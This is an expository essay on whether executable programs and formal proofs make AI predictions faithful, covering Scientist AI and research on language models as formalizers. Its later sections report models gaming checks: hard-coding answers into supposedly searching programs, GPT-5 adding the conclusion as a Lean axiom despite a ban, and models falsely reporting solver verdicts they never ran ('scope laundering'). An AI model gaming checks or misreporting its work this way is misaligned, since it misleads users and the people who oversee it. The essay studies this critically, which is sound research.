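The Neural Theorizer, which Baek and colleagues introduced in 2026, learns the language of its theories and the interpreter together. Its data are pairs of observations, such as a picture before and after a change. One network encodes the first picture as a list of numbers, the state *s*₁. A second network, the "theory programmer", looks at the current state and the target picture and picks a symbol *z* from a small learned set. A third network applies the symbol:

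*s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₖ, *z*ₖ)

The system repeats this until the state, turned back into a picture, matches the target. The list of symbols is the theory. Training favors short lists by multiplying the error after each additional step by a factor greater than 1.

Baek and colleagues test whether the list is a reusable theory by inferring it from one pair and running it on another starting picture to which the same hidden change applies. In a grid world where an object moves up, down, left or right, training included a third of the possible combinations of one to three moves. The inferred program gave the right result for the new picture 93.3% of the time on combinations not seen in training, and 84.5% of the time on longer programs of up to eight moves.

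A rival system stored its theory as one continuous vector. On familiar kinds of change, it reproduced the picture it had been shown 97.5% of the time but got the new picture right only 0.1% of the time. The vector apparently stored the answer itself, much as a hard-coded program does. A short list of symbols has far less capacity to store an answer this way.

Search can matter as much as the language. In another task, the hidden operations were multiplication by 2, 3, 5 and 7. To explain how 73 becomes 273,750, the system has to find six multiplications in a row. On longer programs like this, its first choice of symbols worked on a new number only about 2% of the time. When it sampled 1,024 programs and took a vote among them, the rate rose to about 70% in the two versions with more training data.

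These theories execute, and in the transfer test the first pair of pictures can influence the second prediction only through the symbols. But a reader can't interpret a list such as 4, 4, 11 on its own, because the weights of *f* determine what symbol 4 does. Training also pushes every intermediate state to correspond to a valid picture, so the reader can watch a theory run step by step. The reader can also run symbol 4 on several pictures and see the object move left each time, but "symbol 4 means left" is then a hypothesis about a network, and it could fail on an untested picture. Baek and colleagues note that the learned operations may not match human concepts or real causes. They could compare the symbols with the true operations in their tests, but this would not be possible for an unexplained phenomenon.

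### Answering without running the theory

A theory may be easy to read and still too slow to use. This short probabilistic program is a theory of wet grass:

```
rain = flip(0.2)
sprinkler = flip(0.3)
wet = rain or sprinkler
```

`flip(0.2)` is true with probability 0.2. Running the program forwards simulates a day. The question "The grass is wet, so did it rain?" goes backwards, from effect to cause. An exact calculation adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the grass is wet, which gives 0.44, and then divides the part with rain, 0.2, by this total to get about 0.45.

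*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses rain and wet grass to explain why its proposed system, Scientist AI, cannot rely on exact inference. Most questions mention only a few of the relevant variables, and the calculation has to cover every combination of values the others could take, under every theory that might be true. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations, but fifty have about 10¹⁵, and in general no known shortcut avoids this growth. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on a page, but no computer can calculate perfect play.

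Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. The system might run the grass program a million times and get about 440,000 days with wet grass, of which about 200,000 are rainy. A network trained on these days learns to output a probability of rain of roughly 0.45 when the input is wet grass. After training, each answer takes one quick pass through the network, without running the program.

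At this point the theory no longer determines the prediction. If someone changes the probability of rain in the program from 0.2 to 0.4, the exact answer rises to 0.69, but the network keeps giving 0.45 until someone retrains it. Even with the original program, the network might output 0.43 instead of 0.45, and nothing in the code would explain the difference.

### The Scientist AI design

Scientist AI would apply this method to theories about the whole world. It has two main parts, both neural networks. One of them, the world model, generates causal theories. Each theory consists of statements in ordinary or formal language and a record of which statements are direct causes of which. The world model should produce theories in proportion to their posterior probability, so short theories that fit the data appear most often.

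The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the answer's probability. It is meant to approximate the posterior predictive, which the previous section described as the average over all theories, unless the question assumes a particular theory. It learns from synthetic data, which the system generates by simulating the theories, and can also learn from real data. The proposal does not use Markov chain Monte Carlo as its main method because that method can be very slow and can miss whole groups of good theories.

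The case for trusting the inference machine rests on its training objective, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the probabilities that the theories imply. The loss is zero only when the two agree exactly, and this solution is unique except on questions whose probability is undefined. Because the system can generate unlimited synthetic data, only computing power should limit the network's accuracy, whereas a network that imitates human answers can do no better than its examples allow.

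This argument concerns a limit that no real network reaches, and it gives no estimate of how far a given network is from that limit on a given question. Training can also miss good theories entirely. In the proposal's analogy, searching for them is like trying to find all the world's mountains with an altimeter and no sight. However many places the person visits, there may be a peak somewhere else. The suggested remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. To account for smaller errors, the system would put an interval around each probability, and anyone using the system to block dangerous actions would set a stricter threshold when the interval is wide.

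Work along these lines had so far covered only short theories in narrow domains, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges.

The proposal also allows the inference machine to estimate a theory's likelihood, which is how probable the theory makes the data. The system needs the likelihood to decide how much weight to give the theory. A large theory and a large body of data each describe only some aspects of the world, so calculating the likelihood requires another sum over everything left unstated. If the network is bad at working out a theory's consequences, it will tend to underestimate the likelihood, and the system will give the theory less weight.

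The proposal treats this partly as an advantage. Quantum physics is more general than chemistry, but nobody can use its equations directly to predict how a large molecule behaves. A system with limited computing power would come to prefer chemistry for such predictions, as scientists do. But someone reading an explanation could not tell from a low weight whether the theory fits the data badly or the network is unable to work out what the theory predicts. Listing all the theories with their weights would fully explain an exact average, but it would not be enough here, because the weights are partly outputs of the network.

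### What the explanations would explain

The theories themselves should be fairly readable, because the prior favours short ones and a theory splits the world into many small mechanisms, each with few variables. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that the answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". It compares the inference machine to a physicist who knows the equations for a flowing liquid but judges how water will move by an intuition that is hard to put into words.

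It replies that users could ask the system for more detail about any part of a justification, and then for more detail about that. The statements in an explanation would also have to fit together, which the system would measure by the probability that all of them are true.

A detailed explanation would help a user who wants to know whether a prediction is justified, because it has more steps to check against the evidence. It would not help a user who wants to know why the network gave 0.43, because the explanation comes after the answer and can be coherent without describing the computation that produced it. For example, Claude claimed to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had computed the sum another way. A more detailed account of carrying would have been equally coherent and would still have misdescribed the computation.

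### The later version from LawZero

LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, has since set out the mathematics in more detail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats a causal theory as a program that takes any statement about the world and returns the mechanism that makes it true or false. These programs, a prior over them and the data together define an exact posterior. A neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate this posterior and answers questions without running the programs.

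The Predictor can return a probability directly. Alternatively, a second network, the Explainer, can propose relevant statements whose truth is unknown. The Predictor then judges how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages its answers over many samples of which ones are true.

Suppose the question is whether a road is slippery, and the Explainer proposes the statement "it rained last night". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.45. It puts the chance of a slippery road at 0.8 if it rained and 0.3 if it did not. With enough samples, the answer approaches

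0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.525.

This restores part of the link, because the system calculates the answer from the stated probabilities. Raising the 0.45 to 0.69 would raise the answer to 0.645, and a reader can check the arithmetic. But the 0.45, the 0.8 and the 0.3 are all direct outputs of a neural network, and nothing explains them unless the Explainer breaks them down further. Bengio and colleagues use the same symbol for a direct answer and an averaged one. A real system would need to record which method it used, because the statements explain only the averaged answer.

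The Predictor is called "honest", meaning that its answers are calibrated and that it doesn't choose them for their effects. Such a predictor could still be unfaithful in the sense used here, since a well-calibrated probability of 0.45 may come from a computation that nobody can read.

Bengio and colleagues are also more explicit about their assumptions. They assume that, as training goes on, the Predictor's error exceeds a shrinking margin on a smaller and smaller share of the questions people ask. If so, the Predictor will rarely be confident when the exact posterior is not. But "rarely" applies to the whole mix of questions, so after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be badly wrong about unusual ones.

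The paper also discusses knowledge that the network has but does not state. It argues that an explanation that only looked plausible would tend to contain inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. But it acknowledges that this does not fully solve the problem, because the network could hold beliefs that it cannot express in words and that never appear in an explanation. The paper contains no experiments, and it describes one important stage, converting raw text into suitable training data, only as a list of requirements.

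### Checking the network against the theory

When a theory is small enough to run, a system can compare the network's answers with the theory's. In the grass example, counting the rainy days among 10,000 simulated days with wet grass would be precise enough to show that a network's answer of 0.43 differs from the theory's 0.45. If the system then reported the program's result instead of the network's, the program would again explain the reported answer.

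Checking a random sample of answers against direct execution gives a weaker assurance about the rest. If 300 randomly chosen answers all agree with direct execution to within some tolerance, we can be 95% confident that the network disagrees on fewer than 1% of such questions, because a network that disagreed on 1% would pass all 300 checks only about 5% of the time. The check tests the network's outputs, not its reasoning, and covers only the kinds of questions in the sample. The network is used because many questions are too hard to execute directly, so its answers to them can't be checked this way, and a network that does well on small theories may do badly on large ones.

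Bengio and colleagues show how users could allow for the error if they knew its size. Suppose that, with high probability, the Predictor's output differs from the exact posterior by at most *δ*. If the output lies between *l* + *δ* and *h* − *δ*, then the exact value lies between *l* and *h* with the same high probability. For example, if *δ* is 0.3 percentage points, a user who wants to block every action with at least a 1% chance of serious harm would allow only actions that the Predictor rates below 0.7%. But the paper leaves measuring this error to future work, and users can't apply the rule without a value for *δ*.

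Where possible, it is better to let the network guide the computation without giving the final answer. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains language models to predict what programs will do when run, including programs the models wrote themselves, and uses the predictions to choose among candidate solutions. Predicting a program's behavior instead of running it can save a lot of time, because a single run takes up to nine hours in some machine-learning tasks. If the system then runs the chosen program and reports its output, a wrong prediction can make it choose a worse program, but that program still explains the output.

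Probabilistic inference has a similar technique, called importance sampling. The network proposes possible explanations of the data, and the program calculates how much each one should count. Suppose a poorly trained network proposes "rain" for 60% of the wet days and "no rain" for the other 40%. According to the program, the probability of rain and wet grass together is 0.2, and the probability of wet grass without rain is 0.24. The system gives each proposal a weight equal to the program's probability divided by the network's:

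rain: 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.333

no rain: 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6

Rain then receives a share of

(0.6 × 0.333) / (0.6 × 0.333 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.45,

which is the exact answer, although the network proposed rain far too often. As long as the network gives every possible explanation some chance, its mistakes only increase the number of samples the system needs. If someone changes the program, the weights change with it, and the answer follows without any retraining.

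The method requires a theory that assigns definite probabilities, as a probabilistic program does. Many of Scientist AI's theories would be written in ordinary language, so the network would have to supply those probabilities too.

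## Errors before and after execution

A language model usually writes the program, and it often also reads the output and writes the answer that the user sees. The output follows from the code, but execution can't fix a program that encodes the wrong problem or an answer that misstates the output.

### Three people and three chairs

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy have to sit in chairs 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. Ann must sit somewhere to the left of Bob, and Cy may not sit in chair 1. This program searches for a seating:

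```
from itertools import permutations

for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

It goes through the possible seatings and prints the first one that passes both rules. The output is `1 2 3`, which puts Ann in chair 1, Bob in chair 2 and Cy in chair 3. But a language model might find this seating while it is still thinking about the problem, and then write a hard-coded program:

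```
print(1, 2, 3)
```

Both programs produce the same correct output, and both are faithful by construction because each output follows from the code. But the one-line program contains no reasoning for the seating. The model did that reasoning in its chain of thought, which is not guaranteed to be faithful.

If Cy's rule changes to "not in chair 3", we replace `cy != 1` with `cy != 3` in the searching program, and it prints `1 3 2`, with Cy in the middle. The hard-coded program has no rule to edit, so it still prints `1 2 3`, which puts Cy in the forbidden chair.

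A program can also contain just part of an answer that the model chose beforehand. For example, it might fix Ann in chair 1 and search for seats for the other two. This works under both versions of Cy's rule. But if Cy had to sit in chair 1, the program would find nothing, even though Ann could move to chair 2 and Bob to chair 3. The model might also order the search so that its own answer comes up first. This does little harm, because the program still checks each seating against the rules before printing it.

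### How often models solve the problem first

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, noticed that language models asked to formalize a problem sometimes worked through it at length and then hard-coded the result. In their tests, formalizing was less accurate than answering directly in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

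*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (November 2026), by several of the same researchers, measures how common this is. It counts a passage as solver-like if the model assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns (the chairs, in the seating example). Deciding how to write a rule in code doesn't count.

The 2,000 chains of thought, each with the program that followed, came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. Closed models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini were left out because users can see at most a summary of their reasoning. The four datasets covered calendar scheduling, planning a day of meetings around a city, zebra puzzles and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models wrote some programs in Python and others in a declarative language, and most of the prompts told them to let the program do the solving. Another language model labeled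 the text, and its labels matched a person's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

Solver-like passages appeared in 85% of the chains and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the chains, these passages alone contained a complete answer. On the city-meeting task, the amount of this text nearly tripled from the smallest third of the problems to the largest third, where a solver should help most. Solver-like text made no detectable difference to accuracy.

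Most programs then recomputed the answer from the rules. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took some or all of the answer from the chain of thought. The last column of the table covers cases where that answer was wrong.

| How the program got its answer | Programs | Correct despite a wrong answer in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Some decisions fixed in advance | 88 | 1 of 13 |
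| Search arranged to reach the model's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent search | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

Unlike a hard-coded program, an independent one can correct the model's own mistake. But 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the chain of thought. The model had probably misread the problem before writing either one, and so gave the program a wrong rule to search with.

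All 26 hard-coded programs that printed a right answer passed the test of their output. The test judged these answers correctly, and it would also have caught the 19 wrong ones. Each of these datasets comes with a checker that can test any proposed answer. Without a checker, a user has to rely on the solver, which a hard-coded program does not use.

Forty of the 47 hard-coded programs came from GPT-OSS writing Python for the city-meeting task. In its reasoning for one of them, the model calculated that leaving Nob Hill at 10:58 and traveling for 17 minutes would mean reaching the Presidio at 11:15, in time for a two-hour meeting with Robert. The program just prints a list of four finished sentences containing these times. It doesn't calculate the times, so if the trip took 25 minutes, someone would have to rewrite the sentences by hand.

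When GPT-OSS had to state the same problems as conditions for a constraint solver, it hard-coded none of them, though it fixed some decisions in advance in 14 of 100 programs. In Python, the model has to design the search itself, including the order in which to try visiting people. This may be why Python led to more solver-like text than the declarative languages did on all four datasets.

### Hiding the values

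The researchers tried warning the model in the prompt, either not to work out the answer first and then write code that prints it, or not to put the given values into calculations at all. Each warning reduced the solver-like share of the text by about a quarter and left accuracy unchanged. The number of hard-coded programs from GPT-OSS fell from 40 to 0 with the first warning and to 1 with the second. The number with some decisions fixed in advance rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell from 11 to 7 with the second, so some of the hard-coding had only become less visible.

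Putting five problems into one prompt cut the solver-like text by 62% per problem, but the rest of the reasoning shrank about as much, and accuracy fell by about six percentage points.

Hiding the values worked far better. The researchers replaced every name, time and place with a placeholder such as `Person1` or `T3`, and the program received the real values only when it ran. Solver-like text fell by 97%, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance. On the city-meeting task in Python, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 66% to 82%, partly because the model could no longer copy its own wrong answers into the program.

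The seating example shows why this works. If the model is given only the rule that Cy may not sit in chair `X`, any fixed seating could break it, because Cy has to sit somewhere and `X` might be that chair. The program therefore has to contain the rule. In the formula *y* = *I*(*h*)(*x*), the values move from the program *h* to the input *x*. The program then also works for other values of `X`, so users can test it on cases they can check by hand.

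The researchers tested placeholders on only two models and the two scheduling tasks, where values are easy to separate from the structure of the problem. Qwen's reasoning also grew by 54%, apparently because it included doubts about the hidden values. The method does not help when a problem's difficulty is in its wording.

### Proofs from the wrong premises

A model can also put the answer into the premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from the axioms, the statements a proof may assume. But when a language model writes the axioms itself, it can make a proof succeed by writing the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming if the proof would have failed with an accurate translation of the premises, whether or not the model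 intended it.

One study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, each with a few premises and a conclusion to prove, refute or call uncertain. When a model wrote the axioms and the proof in a single pass, it showed little sign of gaming, and between 94% and 98% of its definite verdicts were correct.

Kim and colleagues then told the models which answer to prove, to put more pressure on them. They ran every problem twice, once for each answer. Accurate axioms can't support both answers unless the premises contradict each other, so a model that proves both must have changed the translation. After the researchers removed problems with faulty premises or labels, GPT-5 did this on at most 4 of the 203 problems from one dataset, and DeepSeek-R1 on none. On the other 100 problems, the counts ranged from 3 to 11, partly because the questions were ambiguous. The models usually reported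 that they had failed to find a proof.

In another version, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with instructions to write the proof without changing them. This was meant to keep the translation faithful, but GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Two of these runs were on faulty problems. Of the other 105 additions, 59 stated the conclusion as an axiom, 17 supplied common knowledge, 13 invented facts, and 12 contradicted the existing axioms, which allows any statement to be proved. GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly after its first attempts at a proof had failed.

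These additions are easy to find by comparing the two lists of axioms. They would also be easy to prevent. The ban existed only in the prompt, and if the system instead kept the original axioms and accepted only a proof from the model, an added axiom would never reach Lean.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms. Its errors were already in the translation. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The problem leaves out a rule that the proof needs, which is that whoever wins the most medals in the place where the games are held also wins the most at the games.

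GPT-5 translated the premise as a fact about a place and the conclusion as a fact about an event. It couldn't connect them, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, but it still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the premise and the conclusion as `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`, and its chain of thought included the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial. It answered "true", which matches the dataset's label. GPT-5's more careful translation led to an answer that counts as wrong.

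Comparing the stages could not reveal this error because they did not differ. Claude Opus 4.5, the language model that judged the translations, also missed it. Kim and colleagues manually checked 50 of the model's judgments and found six errors it had overlooked. But a person who compares the axiom in the code with the premise can see that Tokyo is missing.

### What a contract leaves unsaid

The missing rule about Tokyo is harmless common sense, and most people would add it without noticing. In legal texts, people disagree about which unstated assumptions are acceptable. One clause in *Know Your Limits* allows a recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This rules out purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause doesn't say that it does.

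The researchers relabeled 400 examples from a collection of real non-disclosure agreements according to strict logic. In 71 cases the label changed from "follows" to "undecided". Even with written guidelines, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether the text gave enough support.

Language models that translated these clauses often added rules. One clause requires each party to return materials on request. Its translation also contained permissions and provisions about which obligations survive, none of which are in the clause. These additions differ from GPT-5's added conclusions because the prompt called for explicit background assumptions. The model had to choose these assumptions without a standard for which ones a lawyer would accept.

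Some models also produced translations that failed to run. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of the programs from Llama 3.1 8B were still unusable, compared with none from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Know Your Limits* proposes having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict from "undecided", then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. The researchers haven't tested this, but it seems sensible because a lawyer can judge one explicit assumption much more easily than a page of logic.

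### Checking a translation

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the formulas that language models write are well formed, but far fewer mean what the original text means. Prompting the model to ask clarifying questions or to break the text into smaller parts reduces these errors, but no method yet guarantees their absence. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested programs for scheduling-type problems and found that the most common wrong result from a solver was a solution that broke the real constraints. It traces most of the audited cases to a misreading of the problem text.

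A small slip can completely change what a statement means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a textbook theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for example, an interval with its endpoints) has a highest value. One Lean version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, so it is false for the empty set. Another changes "there is a point at least as high as every other" to "for every point there is one at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Current pipelines accept both as valid output.

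Testing whether true statements stay true under translation doesn't solve this either. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes a translator that first decides whether an argument is valid, then outputs `0 = 0` if it is and `0 = 1` if it isn't. Every verdict could be correct, but the output, like a hard-coded program, would contain only the answer and nothing of the argument.

One practical check is a round trip, which translates the code back into ordinary language, formalizes the result again and compares the two formal versions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses disagreement between them to find the step that went wrong and repairs only that step. Suppose `>` means "to the right of", and a model writes `ann > bob` for "Ann sits to the left of Bob". The translation back might be "Ann sits to the right of Bob", and a reader would notice the error. But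 a model that treats `>` as "to the left of" would make the same mistake in both directions, and the two formal versions would agree. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that a round trip is not always a reliable test of the original translation.

The newest models are still poor at finding every error. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had experts link phrases of mathematical text to the matching parts of Lean code in 460 examples and mark each mismatch. They asked eight models to do the same. GPT-6 Astra, the best at finding errors, found all of them in only 34.3% of the examples that had any, and in 4.5% of those that had at least two.

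The information needed to judge a translation was often elsewhere in the text. One algebra textbook defines F early on as either the real or the complex numbers, but a formalization of a later theorem covered only the complex numbers. Expert curators of a well-known benchmark had accepted this formalization before experts revising the benchmark corrected it. When Feng and colleagues withheld such context, making it impossible to tell whether the translation was right, the best model reported this in only 28.2% of cases and gave a definite verdict in most of the others.

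Even when the theorem is right, the formal proof may not match the one that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, so a user might wrongly conclude that Lean had verified the original argument.

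Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper uses four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and reaches its result in a different way. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean code proves the theorem, but the paper's version of this step still needs human review. Anyone who reads only the paper is in a similar position to a user of the second bell system, because the explanation they see isn't the one that produced the result.

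### Reporting the result

A language model can also make errors when it reports a program's result to the user, even if the program never ran. In *Know Your Limits*, models were supposed to run a solver on formulas they were given. Often they ran nothing and claimed that a statement followed from the contract or contradicted it, when the solver's actual verdict was "undecided". The paper calls this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding cases with invalid code, Qwen's rate was 28.6%.

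These false reports are hard to notice because the models' own verdicts were more often right than the solver's, as described earlier. But a user who reads "the solver found a contradiction" will think the verdict follows from the formulas. Ordinary software can prevent false reports by calling the solver directly and recording its output.

Other models do run their code but disregard the result. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied small open models that can run Python while reasoning about mathematics. In one problem, the code correctly gave 17 as the square of the shortest distance from a curve to the origin, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning. In every combination of model and dataset they examined, the model had ignored a correct result from its code in at least 15% of the wrong answers.

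Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring how confident the model was in each token of its code. They told the model to accept the program's result if its confidence was above a threshold, and to think again if it was below. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points. They don't recommend always accepting the result, because the code may be wrong, and the model may well be right to overrule a badly translated program. But when it does, the program no longer explains the answer, so the system should tell the user whether the answer came from the code or the model's own reasoning.

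Sometimes the model only has to put the solver's result into words. Even this takes care, because solvers often test a rule by searching for a case that breaks it. To check that Bob never gets chair 1, one asks the solver for a seating in which he does. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such seating exists, so the rule holds.

In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five open models verdicts of this kind and asked them for the conclusion. With neutral wording, four always got it right, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 reports. Misleading text near the verdict made all five much less reliable. In a separate test, the small version of DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the formula again instead of reporting the verdict, and usually ran out of time.

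Huang and Deng's remedy is to leave the model out of this step. A fixed rule can turn "unsatisfiable" into "Bob never sits in chair 1", which the system shows to the user. This works whenever the answer can be computed from the solver's output, as in all yes-or-no questions. If a long plan or proof needs a summary in ordinary language, the system can show the original output beside it.

### Has the opacity only moved?

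One could conclude that executable theories only move the opacity to an earlier step, and that the guarantee covers the least interesting part of the process, the solver's routine work. Before the solver runs, the model selects the relevant facts, interprets the words and chooses which assumptions to add, all inside a neural network that nobody can read. In most of the chains of thought described above, the model even had a complete answer before it wrote any code.

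The model's decisions end up in a program that people can examine. We can compare `cy != 1` with the sentence about Cy without knowing why the model wrote it. We can also change the line and run the program again, or try the program on a problem whose answer we know. People judge scientific theories the same way, without asking how their authors thought of them. We can't test an ordinary chain of thought like this, because the answer need not follow from it.

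The reply works well for programs that contain rules and take inputs. Anyone can run the search program for the seating problem with each of the three chairs forbidden in turn and check the results by eye. A hard-coded program can't pass this test, as anyone can see by reading its single line.

The reply is weaker for a program that answers one question about one contract. There may be no similar case with a known answer to test it on, and if two trained annotators disagree about a fifth of the labels, a test can't settle which translation is right. Reading the code is then the only check, and the results of Feng and colleagues show how much both models and experts overlook. A chain of thought can contain the same misreadings, so the reader is still better off with the program, but only if someone reads or tests it instead of trusting the answer because a solver computed it.

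Rerunning the program also leaves some questions about the model unanswered. Suppose an auditor finds that a model has added a clause about surviving obligations to its translation of a contract. Deleting the clause and running the solver again will show whether the verdict depended on it, but not why the model added the clause or whether the model will do the same with the next contract.

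## What is hard to express in readable code

People can check a program's rules only if they can read the program. In principle, this shouldn't restrict what an executable theory can state, because a general-purpose language such as Python can express any computation a computer can perform. That includes everything a neural network does, so faithfulness is easy to achieve if the program only has to run. It is much harder to get a faithful program that is also short, possible to find by search, reasonably fast and understandable to a person.

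### A neural network is already a program

Suppose two switches control a lamp, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is on. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, both of these programs predict the lamp correctly:

```
def lamp_rule(a, b):
    return int(a != b)

def lamp_network(a, b):
    h1 = max(0, a + b)
    h2 = max(0, a + b - 1)
    return h1 - 2 * h2
```

The second program is a small neural network. Its two hidden units, `h1` and `h2`, add up the inputs and replace negative totals with 0. The last line then combines them with the weights 1 and −2. When both switches are on, `h1` is 2, `h2` is 1 and the result is 0. The network is as faithful as the rule, but most readers would have to try all four settings to see what it does.

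Larger networks are the same kind of program with more numbers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a yearly contest for solving ARC puzzles, describes two networks that are small for what they achieve. CompressARC has 76,000 weights, and the Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million. Reading out one weight per second would take 21 hours for the first, 81 days for the second, and about 2,200 years for a language model with 70 billion weights. Anyone who releases such a model's weights and the code that runs them has published a faithful theory of its predictions.

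### How simple is simple enough?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. No type of model is simulatable by default, since a very long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, although a single prediction passes through only ten.

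A short program can have the opposite problem:

```
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

The Collatz program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and reaches values as high as 9,232. Each line of the code is clear, but none suggests that two neighbouring numbers will behave so differently. A reader could verify one of the program's predictions by working through the steps, but would have little chance of anticipating it from the code alone.

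Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that engineers should restrict a model from the start to a form that suits its subject. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that may draw on more than 130 factors.

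Rudin argues that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The argument works best for tables whose columns mean something, such as age or number of offences. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels will rarely recognize a bird. Even for tables, finding the best short list of rules can take a lot of computation.

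### A false picture of a faithful program

Here is a program that decides on loans:

```
# Decline applicants with a poor repayment record
def approve(applicant):
    repayment_record = applicant["postcode_score"]
    return repayment_record > 50
```

The decision depends on a score for the applicant's postcode, although the comment and the variable name `repayment_record` suggest that it depends on past repayments. Deleting the comment and renaming the variable to `v1` throughout would not change any decision. The code correctly explains each refusal, but a reader who trusts the comment and the variable name will get the reason wrong.

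Comments and variable names therefore make a program more plausible but not more faithful. They are still useful, since few people could follow a long program full of names like `v1`. But a language model chooses them the way it writes any other text, so they can be wrong without any intent to deceive, as with the bonus labelled "regularisation" in the probabilistic programs described earlier. A careful reader checks each name against the line that computes its value. A stricter test is to delete the comments and replace the names with neutral ones, which shows how much of the explanation was in the code.

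The label `postcode_score` is different because the program uses it to look up data. But even that label could be wrong if the database's builders stored something else in the column. Lipton makes the related point that a person can understand a model's parts only if each of its inputs means something on its own.

These problems get worse as programs get longer. Line 12 of a program might set the pass mark to 50, and line 640 might raise it to 70 for applicants under 25. Someone who reads only the first hundred lines would have the wrong pass mark for those applicants, even if they understand those lines correctly. A long program may also contain a detailed function for checking income that it never calls, which would lead many readers to believe that income affects the decision. People can misjudge even short programs, as the crowd workers did when they rejected correct date calculations.

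### Rich languages and the cost of search

Adding operations to a language makes some theories shorter and the rest harder to find. Suppose a language has 20 basic operations and a rule needs eight of them in a row. There are 20⁸, or about 26 billion, programs of that length. If someone adds 80 operations that let the rule be written in four steps, the search has to cover only 100⁴, or 100 million, programs, which is 256 times fewer. If none of the new operations helps, the rule still needs eight steps, and the search has to cover 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, programs.

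Language models can guide the search for a program, but they still need many attempts. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) reports that, in one try per puzzle, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a correct program for 20.75% of ARC puzzles, GPT-4.1 for 8%, and the Qwen-2.5-Coder models for at most 2.25%. Sampling 6,000 programs per puzzle greatly improved the Qwen results, and using half of those samples for repairs improved them further. The smaller models could evidently write many of the correct programs, but had a low chance of doing so on any one try.

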